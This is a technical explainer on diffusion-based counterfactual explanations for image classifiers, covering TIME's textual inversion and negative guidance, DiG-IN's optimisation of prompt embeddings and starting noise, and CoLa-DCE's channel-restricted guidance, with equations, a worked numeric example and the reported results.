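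### Learning a word from pictures

TIME relies on textual inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, developed so that people could put their own cat or teapot into generated pictures. A text-to-image model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. A text encoder then turns the embeddings into the condition that guides the generator. Textual inversion adds a new token and searches for the embedding $e$ that best helps the generator to denoise a set of example images $D$:

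$$e^* = \arg\min_{e}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;t,\;\epsilon}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, C(e))\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here $z_t$ is the encoded image $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, and $C(e)$ is a prompt that contains the new token, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. This is the same loss that was used to train the generator, but now the generator and the text encoder stay fixed and only $e$ changes. The best embedding makes the images generated from the prompt as close as possible to the example images.

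Gal and colleagues used three to five images per object and started the search from the embedding of a rough description such as "cat". Their tokens preserved details that human captions missed, such as the colour pattern of a teapot. They were worse at precise shapes and tended to capture the general idea of an object. That would weaken an explanation of a classifier that relies on exact shape or fine texture.

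"An Image is Worth One Word" describes an experiment in which a replacement for the word "doctor", learned from a small, diverse set of pictures, made the generator draw doctors who varied more in gender and ethnicity. This is encouraging for TIME because it shows that example images can override some of what a generator associates with a word. LDCE uses a written prompt, "a photo of a smiling person", which leaves those associations in place.

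### Context tokens and class tokens

TIME applies textual inversion in two stages.

1. Learn context tokens from all the training images, with a prompt of the form "A [context] picture". These tokens should capture what the images have in common. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, every picture shows a face.
2. Ask the classifier to label every training image. For each class $i$, learn class tokens from $D_i = \{x \in D : f(x) = i\}$, the images that the classifier $f$ assigns to that class. The prompt is now "A [context] image with a [class $i$]", and the context tokens stay as they are.

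Jeanneret and colleagues used three tokens for the context and three for each class, and trained each set for 800 steps with 64 images per step. The tokens start with the meanings the generator has already learned for ordinary words, though training can move them away from those meanings. For the smile classifier, the context tokens start as "centered", "realistic" and "celebrity", and the class tokens start as three copies of "smile" or three copies of "serious".

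The finished prompts, $C_i$ for the source class and $C_j$ for the target class, share their context and differ only in their class tokens. The classifier influenced the prompts only by sorting the images.

### Recovering the photograph exactly

To edit a photograph, TIME first inverts it under the source prompt, then runs the generator forwards from the resulting noisy state under the target prompt. If the inversion is inexact, the result will differ from the photograph even if the prompt stays the same, and a person can't tell which differences relate to the class.

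Ordinary DDIM inversion is inexact. Collecting the terms of a deterministic DDIM step gives

$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\,\epsilon(z_t), \qquad a_t = \sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}, \qquad b_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}}.$$

Solving for $z_t$ requires the noise prediction $\epsilon(z_t)$, which itself depends on the unknown $z_t$. DDIM inversion uses $\epsilon(z_{t-1})$ instead, assuming that neighbouring steps have nearly the same prediction. *EDICT* (Wallace, Gokul and Naik, 2022) found that this works fairly well without a prompt but fails with classifier-free guidance, because the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions changes erratically from step to step when the noise is high.

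The reconstruction test used 5,000 photographs, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.030 without a prompt and 0.420 with a guided caption. The second figure corresponds to a typical error of about a third of the range from black to white. Using 200 steps instead of 50 raised the guided error to 0.497.

EDICT, their solution, keeps two copies of the noisy image, $u_t$ and $v_t$, and uses each to update the other:

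$$u' = a_t u_t + b_t\,\epsilon(v_t), \qquad v' = a_t v_t + b_t\,\epsilon(u').$$

Both steps can be undone exactly because every prediction this requires is at a known state. Given $u'$ and $v'$, we compute $\epsilon(u')$ and solve the second equation for $v_t$. We then compute $\epsilon(v_t)$ and solve the first equation for $u_t$.

A made-up example with single numbers shows how DDIM and EDICT inversion differ. Let $a = 1$, $b = -0.1$ and $\epsilon(z) = z^2$, and start from 2. A DDIM step gives $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$, and its approximate inversion gives $1.6 + 0.1 \times 1.6^2 = 1.856$ instead of the original 2. With EDICT, $u$ and $v$ both start at 2, and a step gives $u' = 1.6$ and $v' = 2 - 0.1 \times 1.6^2 = 1.744$. Inverting the step gives $v = 1.744 + 0.256 = 2$ and then $u = 1.6 + 0.4 = 2$.

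Over many steps the copies can drift apart and produce distorted images, so EDICT mixes them after each step:

$$u_{t-1} = p\,u' + (1-p)\,v', \qquad v_{t-1} = p\,v' + (1-p)\,u_{t-1}.$$

This averaging is also reversible. It multiplies the gap between the copies by $p^2$, so inversion divides the gap by $p^2$ at every step. With the usual $p = 0.93$, this division alone magnifies the gap about 160-fold over 35 steps. A much smaller $p$ would magnify rounding errors until the inversion failed. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend values from 0.9 to 0.97 for 50 steps and calculate in double precision.

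EDICT's reconstruction error was 0.015 with or without a prompt, the same as the error of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone. In TIME, any difference beyond the autoencoder's own error therefore comes from the change of prompt. EDICT requires twice as many generator calls.

EDICT's steps can be inaccurate even though they are exactly reversible. *Rex* (2025), a later work on reversible solvers, cites a proof that EDICT is a zero-order method, so smaller steps do not reliably reduce its total error. It also describes EDICT as generally unsuitable in practice. EDICT still recovers the photograph, but the noisy state it passes through may not be one the generator would normally produce.

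### Pushing away from the source class

When Jeanneret and colleagues first combined the tokens with EDICT, they could reproduce the photographs but found many of them hard to change. They had used ordinary classifier-free guidance, $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(C_j) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)$, where the strength $w$ is $\eta - 1$ in the earlier notation. This formula steers the image towards the target class, but nothing in it steers the image away from the source class. To add such a term, start with the target prediction, add $w$ times the direction towards the target, and subtract $w$ times the direction towards the source:

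$$\epsilon_\theta(C_j) + w\big[\epsilon_\theta(C_j) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big] - w\big[\epsilon_\theta(C_i) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big] = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(C_j) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(C_i).$$

The empty prompt cancels, and the source prompt takes its place. Jeanneret and colleagues call this negative guidance. By the same use of Bayes' rule as before,

$$\epsilon_\theta(C_j) - \epsilon_\theta(C_i) \approx -\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\log\frac{p(C_j|z_t)}{p(C_i|z_t)},$$

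so the guidance now increases the odds of the target class over the source class. These are the generator's odds, calculated from the learned tokens, and the target classifier has no part in them.

TIME also uses negative guidance during inversion, with the two prompts exchanged. This helps to explain why ordinary guidance was too weak. If inversion and regeneration used the same noise prediction, the photograph would come back unchanged, so the edit comes from the difference between the two predictions. Write $\Delta = \epsilon_\theta(C_j) - \epsilon_\theta(C_i)$. With ordinary guidance in both directions, the empty prompt cancels and the difference is $(1+w)\Delta$. With negative guidance it is

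$$\big[(1+w)\epsilon_\theta(C_j) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(C_i)\big] - \big[(1+w)\epsilon_\theta(C_i) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(C_j)\big] = (1+2w)\,\Delta.$$

At $w = 4$, the push grows from $5\Delta$ to $9\Delta$. This calculation is exact only at the start of regeneration, when the two runs are in the same noisy state. Still, it suggests that negative guidance works mostly by pushing harder in the same direction.

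### Retries and ablations

Inversion stops after $\tau$ of the 50 steps, before the image becomes pure noise, and a larger $\tau$ erases more of the photograph. For smiles, TIME first tries $\tau = 25$ with a strength of $w = 3$. If the classifier's label doesn't flip, TIME starts again with $(\tau, w)$ set to (30, 4), then (35, 4) and finally (35, 6). For age, the settings are (30, 4), (30, 6), (35, 4) and (35, 6). TIME runs the classifier on edits only in this loop. The results determine how strong the final edit is, but they do not change the tokens or the direction of the edit.

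Jeanneret and colleagues measured the effect of depth and strength on 1,000 CelebA-HQ faces with the smile classifier. Each cell gives the flip rate and the face similarity to the original:

| Depth | $w = 3$ | $w = 4$ | $w = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.1%, 0.896 | 41.0%, 0.857 | 50.1%, 0.823 |
| 30 | 62.1%, 0.815 | 74.0%, 0.771 | 80.8%, 0.730 |
| 35 | 87.1%, 0.723 | 92.9%, 0.673 | 95.0%, 0.631 |

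Increasing the depth or strength of an edit flips more labels and makes the person less recognisable. The paper advises raising the strength before the depth when an edit fails, but its results don't clearly support this. Starting from depth 30 and strength 4, raising the strength to 5 gives a flip rate of 80.8% and a similarity of 0.730, while changing to depth 35 and strength 3 gives 87.1% and 0.723.

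They also removed one component at a time at depth 35 and strength 4:

| Version | Flip rate | Face similarity | Correlation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 92.9% | 0.673 | 3.03 |
| Generic description instead of context tokens | 73.9% | 0.748 | 2.41 |
| Ordinary instead of negative guidance | 75.9% | 0.775 | 2.34 |
| One token instead of several | 88.1% | 0.718 | 3.02 |

Every component raises the flip rate but also makes the edited face less like the original, so it is useful to compare versions that flip about the same share of labels. The full method at (30, 4) flips 74.0% with a similarity of 0.771. Ordinary guidance at (35, 4) does about as well on both measures and has a better correlation difference, 2.34 against 2.66. Single tokens at (35, 4) nearly match the full method at (35, 3). The context tokens help a little more, since the version without them flips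 73.9% with a similarity of only 0.748, though its correlation difference is also better.

The results at depth 35 are consistent with the calculated pushes. Ordinary guidance at $w = 4$ has a push of $5\Delta$, a flip rate of 75.9% and a similarity of 0.775. Negative guidance at strengths 3, 4 and 5 has pushes of $7\Delta$, $9\Delta$ and $11\Delta$, flip rates of 87.1%, 92.9% and 95.0%, and similarities of 0.723, 0.673 and 0.631. The flip rate rises and the similarity falls as the push grows, so the ordinary run looks like a weaker setting of the same method. This reading relies on a single ordinary run and assumes that it used ordinary guidance for inversion too. Jeanneret and colleagues name the higher flip rate as the main advantage of negative guidance, and add that it should allow a smaller depth and so fewer steps.

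### Same predictions, different reasons

A high flip rate does not establish that the edits show what the classifier relies on. Suppose two smile classifiers, $f$ and $g$, give the same label to every image in the collection, but $f$ relies on the mouth and $g$ on the cheeks. The sets $D_i$ and the loss are then identical for both, so training with the same random seed produces the same tokens despite this difference. Inversion and regeneration use only the tokens and the generator, so TIME makes the same candidate edits for $f$ and $g$ to any photograph that both label alike.

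The classifiers can differ only in which candidate they accept. With four attempts, each photograph has five possible outcomes, including failure, so it provides at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information. That information is about how strong an edit must be, not which part of the face matters. In real photographs of smiles, the mouth and the cheeks usually change together. The tokens would probably cover both, so the edit would change both and flip both classifiers' labels. A person comparing the two pictures would probably conclude, wrongly, that $g$ relies on the mouth.

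ACE found that a smile classifier responded to high cheekbones. ACE's edits followed the classifier's gradient, so the appearance of high cheekbones in them was a reason to suspect that the classifier used this feature. The same change in a TIME edit would be much weaker evidence, because smiling raises the cheeks and the tokens could have learned this from the photographs regardless of what the classifier used.

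Classifiers that have similar accuracy but rely on different features are easy to make. In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise young faces, each on portraits with only the top, middle or bottom visible. Their accuracies were 83%, 87% and 86%, compared with 89% for the classifier trained on whole faces, which is the one TIME explains. The middle and bottom classifiers were wrong on 13% and 14% of the images, so they must agree on at least 73%. Yet when Jacob and colleagues edited images using the classifiers' gradients, the edits changed mainly hair colour for the top classifier, wrinkles for the middle one, and facial hair and the neck for the bottom one. TIME would learn its tokens for these classifiers from largely the same images. Running it on all three would be a good test of how much the images they disagree on matter, but Jeanneret and colleagues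 do not report one.

One reply to this argument is that every real classifier makes some mistakes, and these enter the tokens' training sets. If a classifier labels unsmiling people with high cheekbones as smiling, their portraits end up in the smile set and shift the tokens slightly towards high cheekbones. So TIME can learn something about a particular classifier.

The effect is probably small. If 10% of the images in the smile set are mistakes, any accurate classifier would also put the other 90% there, and those images dominate the loss. TIME also sorts the classifier's own training images, on which a classifier usually makes the fewest mistakes.

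Some images count as misclassified only because the dataset labels them wrongly. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label faces independently. Their labels were at least 95% consistent for only 12 of 40 common attributes, and for high cheekbones they agreed about as often as they would by chance. The paper also estimated that about 20% of the faces labelled "mouth slightly open" in CelebA were labelled wrongly.

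To measure how much the classifier's predictions contribute, one could learn a second set of class tokens from the dataset's own labels and compare the edits. If these tokens flipped the classifier just as often and changed the same features, the predictions would have added almost nothing. The TIME paper does not include this comparison. Its method also uses only the classifier's predicted labels, not its confidence, which can differ between two classifiers that agree on every label.

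TIME also checks each finished edit on the classifier itself. If the classifier relied on a feature that the tokens didn't capture, many edits would fail to flip the label. With retries, TIME flipped 97.1% of the smile labels and 89.9% of the age labels, so the tokens usually include something the classifier responds to.

But many different edits can pass this test. *Global Counterfactual Directions* tests five editing directions for the same age classifier, each found from a different portrait. They flipped 96.4% of the labels on average, with little variation, but changed the eyes and chin in visibly different ways. A flip shows that the whole edit was sufficient, so a person still has to find out which part mattered.

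Some ways to find out which part of an edit changed the classifier's label need only the classifier's outputs. Saifullah and colleagues, working with documents, pasted patches of the original image back into the edited one to see which patches restored the original label. In their ACE paper, Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed a real person before and after frowning. The classifier's label changed from "young" to "old".

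A black-box method can also use the classifier earlier, to score many edits before choosing one. *Global Counterfactual Directions* describes making many small variations of one portrait with a diffusion autoencoder, a generator that also stores the content of a face in a short list of numbers. The classifier scores each variation, and a small network learns to predict the scores from these numbers. The network's gradient gives the editing direction. In *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), a vision-language model instead suggests features, such as different kinds of beard, and the classifier's scores show which of them matter. Both approaches could separate $f$ from $g$, provided some edits change the mouth but not the cheeks.

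## What changes when the prompt embeddings and starting noise are themselves optimised?

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) runs Stable Diffusion to the end, passes the finished image to the target classifier, uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the generator's inputs, and runs the generator again. TIME, by contrast, learns its class tokens before it is given the photograph to explain. LDCE does work on the particular photograph, but it corrects the image once at each denoising step and never returns to an earlier step. DiG-IN also does not need the robust classifier used in DVCE, an earlier method that Augustin and Hein worked on.

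*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) optimised a diffusion model's starting noise against a loss on the final image. Its aim was to generate better pictures rather than to explain a classifier. DiG-IN later optimised both the starting noise and the prompt embeddings.

### The sampling run as one function

With deterministic DDIM steps, the finished image depends only on the inputs:

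$$x' = \mathcal{D}\big(z_0(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t))\big).$$

Here $z_T$ is the starting noise, $C_t$ is the embedding of the prompt at step $t$, and $\varnothing_t$ is the embedding of the empty prompt. Normally $C_t$ and $\varnothing_t$ are the same at every step, but DiG-IN gives each step its own pair. It then solves

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)}\; \log p_f(y'|x') - d(x', x),$$

which is the usual counterfactual objective with the generator's inputs as the variables instead of the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient for the prompt embedding at step $t$ is

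$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C_t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial C_t}.$$

The third factor contains all the later denoising steps, so it accounts for how those steps will affect a change after it is made, which LDCE can't do. LDCE applies its classifier to an estimate of the clean image, which is blurry at high noise, whereas DiG-IN always applies its classifier to a finished image.

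Jeanneret and colleagues had rejected this kind of backpropagation for DiME because it needs too much memory. Ordinary backpropagation stores the denoising network's intermediate values for every step. DiG-IN uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only the noisy image between steps and recomputes the rest, one step at a time, during the backward pass. For a 512-pixel picture, each stored image is a 64 by 64 grid with four channels, or 16,384 numbers, so storing the images for all the steps takes very little memory.

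Optimising the prompt embeddings and starting noise takes more computation. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge an "increase in computational cost" but give no running time or memory figure. The settings in the supplement to *DiG-IN* (2024) allow a rough estimate. Each of the optimiser's 20 updates requires a run of 20 denoising steps, with two noise predictions per step, for a total of 800 predictions. Checkpointing repeats these predictions, and the optimisation also needs 800 backward passes through the network. LDCE's ImageNet setting needs about 380 predictions, on a grid a quarter the size. DiG-IN must also invert the photograph first, which requires a separate optimisation.

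### Recovering the photograph with null-text inversion

DiG-IN starts from a noise pattern and prompt that reproduce the photograph. The prompt comes from OpenFlamingo, an image-captioning model. Augustin and colleagues first tried "an image of a" followed by the class name, but the reconstructions were worse, and the class name sometimes became associated with parts of the background that the caption left out. So they wrote captions for fewer than 30 training images in the form "an image of a koala hanging on a tree", and had OpenFlamingo describe the backgrounds of new photographs in the same way.

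Ordinary DDIM inversion is unreliable with classifier-free guidance because the guidance scale amplifies small reconstruction errors (*Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models*, 2026). TIME avoids this problem by using EDICT's reversible sampler. DiG-IN keeps the ordinary sampler and uses null-text inversion, a method by Mokady and colleagues that adjusts the empty prompt to cancel the errors.

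*Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024) sets out the procedure. First, run DDIM inversion with a guidance scale of 1, where the empty prompt has no effect, and save every intermediate state $z_t^*$. Then start from $z_T^*$ and denoise at the higher scale meant for editing. At each step, before moving on, use gradient descent to find the empty-prompt embedding that brings the result closest to the saved state:

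$$\varnothing_t = \arg\min_{\varnothing}\;\big\|z_{t-1}^* - \mathrm{DDIM}(\bar z_t, \hat C, \varnothing)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\hat C$ is the embedding of the original caption and $\bar z_t$ is the current state of the second run. The embedding found at one step is the starting point for the next. The generator's weights stay fixed.

*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) explains roughly what this optimisation finds. Suppose the second run has stayed on the saved path so far. Its guided prediction is

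$$\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing_t) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(\hat C) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing_t)\big].$$

The saved path used $\epsilon_\theta(\hat C)$ alone. The two agree if $\varnothing_t$ gives the same prediction as $\hat C$, because the bracket is then zero. The optimised empty prompt therefore ends up having nearly the same effect as the caption, even if its exact numbers differ, so one can use the caption in its place and skip the optimisation.

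This has a useful implication for the next stage, where DiG-IN replaces the caption with one that names the target class. Call the new embedding $C$. If $\varnothing_t$ behaves like $\hat C$, then with DiG-IN's guidance scale of 3 the prediction becomes approximately

$$\epsilon_\theta(\hat C) + 3\big[\epsilon_\theta(C) - \epsilon_\theta(\hat C)\big] = 3\,\epsilon_\theta(C) - 2\,\epsilon_\theta(\hat C).$$

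That is TIME's negative guidance with strength $w = 2$, using written class names instead of learned tokens. DiG-IN therefore starts from an edit that pushes the image away from the source class and towards the target class before the classifier has supplied any gradient.

### Swapping the class name without losing the layout

Changing one word in a prompt often changes the whole picture, including the background. DiG-IN limits this by reusing the generator's cross-attention maps, a technique from an editing method called Prompt-to-Prompt.

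Cross-attention is how the denoising network connects the prompt to places in the picture. A cross-attention layer computes a table

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top).$$

$Q$ has one row for each position in the picture (256 rows for a 16 by 16 grid, for example), and $K$ has one row for each token of the prompt. $M_{jk}$ is the weight of token $k$ at position $j$. The layer uses these weights to combine information from the tokens at each position.

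DiG-IN regenerates the photograph with its original caption and saves the tables. It then reuses them for part of the denoising process when it generates an image from the new caption. For example, if the photograph shows a koala in a tree and the new caption says "wombat" instead, the information about the wombat goes where the koala was, and the information about the tree goes where the tree was. Class names can differ in length, so DiG-IN matches their words by the similarity of their embeddings and averages the saved weights accordingly.

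The word swap alone often doesn't produce a counterfactual. In two of the supplement's examples, it gave the target class a confidence of 0.00 and 0.02, which optimisation raised to 0.99. Augustin and colleagues still consider the starting point important, because the optimisation problem is highly non-convex. The optimiser makes only 20 updates and can't be expected to find the best solution from an arbitrary starting point.

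LDCE uses text mainly to filter the classifier's gradient, whereas DiG-IN generates a first version of the edit from the prompt and can then use the classifier's gradient to change the prompt embeddings. After a few updates, the embeddings may no longer correspond to any phrase a person could write.

DiG-IN also uses the classifier's gradient, which TIME, by Jeanneret and colleagues, does not. If two smile classifiers agreed on every label but relied on different parts of the face, DiG-IN would start from the same prompt swap for both, but their gradients would differ, so the final edits could differ too. The edits would differ less if the swap alone made both classifiers confident in the target class, because the classification loss would then start near zero and its gradient would be very weak.

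*FiRe* (2026), a later method, excludes LDCE and TIME from its direct comparisons because they rely on conditioning or supervision beyond the target classifier. The same objection applies to DiG-IN, which also uses a captioning model and a segmentation model.

### A distance that ignores the object

For the distance, DiG-IN needs to know where the object is. Augustin and colleagues found that segmentation models prompted with a class name were unreliable, so they use the attention tables again. They average the weights of the class-name tokens over the first half of the denoising steps, which gives a rough map of the object. They pick five random points from this map and give them to HQ-SAM, a segmentation model that outlines whatever lies at the points. After some smoothing, this yields a mask $S$ that is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere. A smaller copy, $S_z$, fits the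 compressed grid. The distance is

$$d = 25\,\big\|(1-S_z)\odot(z_0 - \mathcal{E}(x))\big\|_2^2 + 250\,\big\|(1-S)\odot(x' - x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. On the object, $1-S$ is zero and changes cost nothing. In the background they count in full. DiG-IN also blends the original background back in during the first denoising steps.

An ordinary pixel distance would penalise turning a black crow into a red cardinal, even though colour is an essential difference between the two birds. With the mask, DiG-IN made this edit, and the classifier gave "cardinal" a confidence of 0.99. The method could also change shapes, for example from a church to a mosque, whereas DVCE mostly altered textures. The same settings worked for ImageNet, bird species, dishes and car models, and with both convolutional networks and vision transformers. LDCE needed different settings for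 each dataset.

But this distance, unlike LDCE's L1 distance, covers only the background and not the whole image, so it doesn't limit changes within the object. Suppose the word swap changes a bird's beak, wings and tail, when changing the beak alone would have changed the classifier's prediction. The classification loss is already low and the distance term excludes the bird, so nothing in the objective restores the original wings and tail.

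The mask can also fail if the caption describes the background poorly. The class-name tokens may then attach to background pixels, and the rough map can be quite inaccurate before HQ-SAM refines it. The mask's outline comes from the original object, so a new object that needs more space is penalised for every pixel outside it.

### Are the edits real changes or adversarial ones?

Adversarial attacks also use a classifier's gradient to search for inputs that raise its confidence, and Augustin and colleagues discuss the resemblance. DiG-IN has some protection because it can't change pixels directly, only the inputs of a generator that tends to produce realistic images. DiG-IN also gives the classifier 16 slightly noisy cutouts of each candidate image, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel values is less likely to work. DVCE's nearly unchanged "weevil" shows that such protection can fail.

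The supplement includes some evidence of the kind that Väth and colleagues used, although only for selected examples. Augustin and colleagues made the same edits with each of four ImageNet classifiers and recorded the confidence of all four in each result. Four of these edits (custard apple to jackfruit, ptarmigan to peacock, kit fox to Arctic fox, and Egyptian to Persian cat) provide 48 cases in which one classifier scored a picture made for another. In 42 of them, its confidence in the target class was at least 0.5. Most of these pictures therefore contain features that other classifiers recognise.

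The classifiers didn't always agree. When EVA-02, a large vision transformer, guided the jackfruit edit, its confidence was 0.81, but the others gave 0.03, 0.22 and 0.28. For an edit from a jeep to a Model T guided by one ConvNeXt network, that network's confidence was 0.91 and a smaller vision transformer's was 0.07. These classifiers may recognise a jackfruit or a Model T by different features, or part of the change may be adversarial. The confidences alone don't show which. Even where the classifiers agree, the jackfruit may have come mainly from the prompt.

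One variant of DiG-IN omits the word swap. Augustin and colleagues used it to edit photographs that EVA-02 had misclassified towards the class in the dataset's label. The caption already contained that class name during inversion, so any change had to come from the optimisation. In one photograph, EVA-02's confidence in "red fox" rose from 0.16 to 0.76, while its confidence in "kit fox" fell from 0.50 to 0.01. Eight of the nine examples shown reached a final confidence between 0.60 and 0.84, not much below what EVA-02 reached with a word swap. These edits were easier, since most of the photographs already showed the target class or something close to it. Still, they are good evidence that the classifier's gradient can make a substantial difference through the embeddings and the noise.

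### What people thought of the pictures

Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with DVCE in a user study. They drew 30 pairs of classes at random from more than 3,000 counterfactuals between similar ImageNet classes, all for the same vision transformer. For each pair, thirty unpaid volunteers saw the original image, four training images of the target class, and the two edits in random order, labelled only A and B.

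| Judgement | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| The edit is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| It shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| It is the better counterfactual | 18.1% | 59.5% |

Participants chose how many pairs to rate, and each pair received between 16 and 26 ratings, for a total of about 590. More people preferred DiG-IN for 23 pairs and DVCE for six, with one tie. For one of those six, 73% preferred DVCE and nobody preferred DiG-IN.

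Augustin and colleagues excluded from the sample every case in which either method left the classifier's confidence in the target class below 0.8, so the study does not measure how often each method succeeds. Some of the gain in realism probably comes from replacing DVCE's ImageNet generator with Stable Diffusion rather than from the optimisation. An edit made with Stable Diffusion and no classifier might have scored well on the first two questions.

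More importantly for an explanation, nobody asked the participants what the classifier relied on, or whether the edits helped them predict its behaviour. For one pair, about 90% of raters found DiG-IN's edit realistic, but only 14% saw meaningful features of the target class, even though the classifier's confidence was at least 0.8. The classifier had responded to something that most raters either didn't see or didn't associate with the class, which could be a subtle feature or an adversarial change. Averaging over 30 pairs hides this case.

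### Background shortcuts

Keeping the background fixed probably helped DiG-IN in the user study, since people tend to expect a counterfactual of a bird to change the bird. But classifiers also use backgrounds. Suppose a classifier recognises fiddler crabs partly by the sand around them. Adding sand alone might be enough to turn a photograph of another crab into a "fiddler crab". DiG-IN's distance penalises adding sand but doesn't penalise changes to the animal, so if redrawing the crab also works, the optimiser will do that instead. A viewer would then conclude that the classifier looks at the crab's body and claws, and wouldn't learn about the sand, however much the classifier relied on it.

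DVCE's distance doesn't penalise changes to the background more than changes to the object. The blog Machine Learning for Science describes how DVCE could help to expose a classifier whose training images for "bee" often contained flowers. With DiG-IN's mask, adding flowers around the insect would incur a large penalty. A classifier that responded only to the background might still force a visible change there, but a shortcut that the classifier uses together with real features of the object would be very hard to find this way.

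Augustin and colleagues look for background shortcuts with a different version of the method. When they study single neurons in a classifier, they maximise or minimise the neuron's activation instead of a class probability, and replace $1-S$ with $S$ in the distance. This penalises changes to the object and leaves the background free to change, which let them show neurons that respond to the surroundings rather than to the animal. They acknowledge in the supplement that the reversed mask has its own bias, since it makes the optimiser more likely to put whatever activates the neuron into the background, even for neurons that normally respond to the object.

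## How have later methods tried to make the classifier's guidance more reliable?

LDCE's filter depends on what the generator associates with a prompt, and it lets through about a tenth of a meaningless gradient. Later methods try other ways to make the gradient more reliable. CoLa-DCE lets it pass through only a few of the classifier's internal channels, and SCE-LITE-HQ replaces it with the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier. CLEAR compares it with the direction in which the generator is already moving the image.

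### CoLa-DCE: a few channels at a time

Each layer of a convolutional network computes a stack of feature maps, called channels. One channel might respond to something like a cock's comb and another to grass. Motzkus and colleagues treat each channel as a concept and let only $k$ of them guide the edit. They split the classifier at one layer into a part $g$, which turns the image into $K$ channels, and a part $h$, which turns the channels into a score for the target class. By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum with one term per channel:

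$$\nabla_x\, h(g(x)) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left(\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial h}{\partial g_j}.$$

Each term is the change to the pixels that would move channel $j$ in the direction that favours the target class. CoLa-DCE keeps $k$ terms and sets the others to zero. To choose them, it computes $\partial h/\partial g_j$ once for the original photograph, sums the values over all positions in each channel, and selects the channels with the largest absolute sums. If a channel should rise on one side of the picture and fall on the other, its values can cancel in this sum. CoLa-DCE uses the same channels for the whole run so that the concepts don't change from step to step.

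An optional second mask sets a chosen channel's gradient to zero wherever it is weak, so that a comb, for example, can only grow near a hen's head. The remaining gradient then goes through LDCE as before, including the consensus filter. The ImageNet results use the same class-conditional generator as LDCE's class version, so they don't test a text-to-image model.

CoLa-DCE also uses patches from other images to show what each channel responds to, and it shows where that feature should change. In one example, a VGG16 network had mislabelled a brambling as a junco, another bird. The edit that corrected the label gave the bird an orange chest, a gray-blue head and slightly different feathers.

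### Choosing the target by nearest miss

CoLa-DCE also replaces LDCE's WordNet-based choice of target class with the one that raised LDCE's own flip rates, the label of the most similar reference image that the classifier labels differently. Motzkus and colleagues relate this to the idea of a "near miss":

$$y' = f(x^*), \qquad x^* = \arg\min_{x'\in X',\; f(x')\neq f(x)} d\big(\kappa(x'),\kappa(x)\big).$$

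The reference set $X'$ is 90% of ImageNet's validation images, and $\kappa$ describes an image by what happens inside the classifier. They tried two such descriptions. One uses a layer's activations. The other uses attributions, which estimate how much each activation contributed to the prediction. These are the results for 1,000 images and a VGG16 with batch normalisation:

| Method | Target class | FID | L1 | Flip rate |
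|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE | WordNet | 55.46 | 12,458 | 85.1% |
| LDCE | Nearest by activation | 59.12 | 12,456 | 93.6% |
| LDCE | Nearest by attribution | 45.56 | 12,443 | 95.6% |
| CoLa-DCE, 20 channels | Nearest by attribution | 44.43 | 13,915 | 82.1% |

The new targets account for almost all of the improvement in FID. Restricting the gradient to 20 channels lowers FID by only another 1.1 points and reduces the flip rate by 13.5 percentage points. The pattern is similar for a ResNet-18. For a vision transformer, the channel restriction leaves FID almost unchanged (53.24 without it, 53.21 with it).

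The L1 distances are harder to interpret. Across the three classifiers, they fall into two narrow groups, near 12,500 and near 14,000. For the VGG16 and the ResNet-18, only CoLa-DCE is in the higher group, so the channel restriction seems to increase the distance. But for the transformer, LDCE with the new targets is in the higher group even without the restriction. Some setting may have differed between the runs.

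A near miss is also an easier target because the classifier already rates the photograph as similar to that class, so a higher flip rate doesn't mean that the guidance has improved. The choice still shows which class the classifier comes closest to confusing with the original. But it doesn't let a person choose the question, such as why the classifier didn't label a particular dog as a husky.

### Does a channel restriction prevent adversarial changes?

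With few channels, the edits are often smaller and easier to follow. When LDCE turned a water ouzel into a red-backed sandpiper, an upside-down bird grew out of the upper part of the original. With few channels, the bird kept its position and its features changed. Ten channels were enough for a flip rate above 75%.

Motzkus and colleagues attribute the lower flip rate to weaker guidance, since most of the gradient has been removed. But CoLa-DCE's algorithm implies that it keeps LDCE's rescaling step, which should make the guidance just as strong with 20 channels as with several hundred. If it does keep that step, their explanation is doubtful, and the lower flip rate would mean that the direction of the guidance is less effective.

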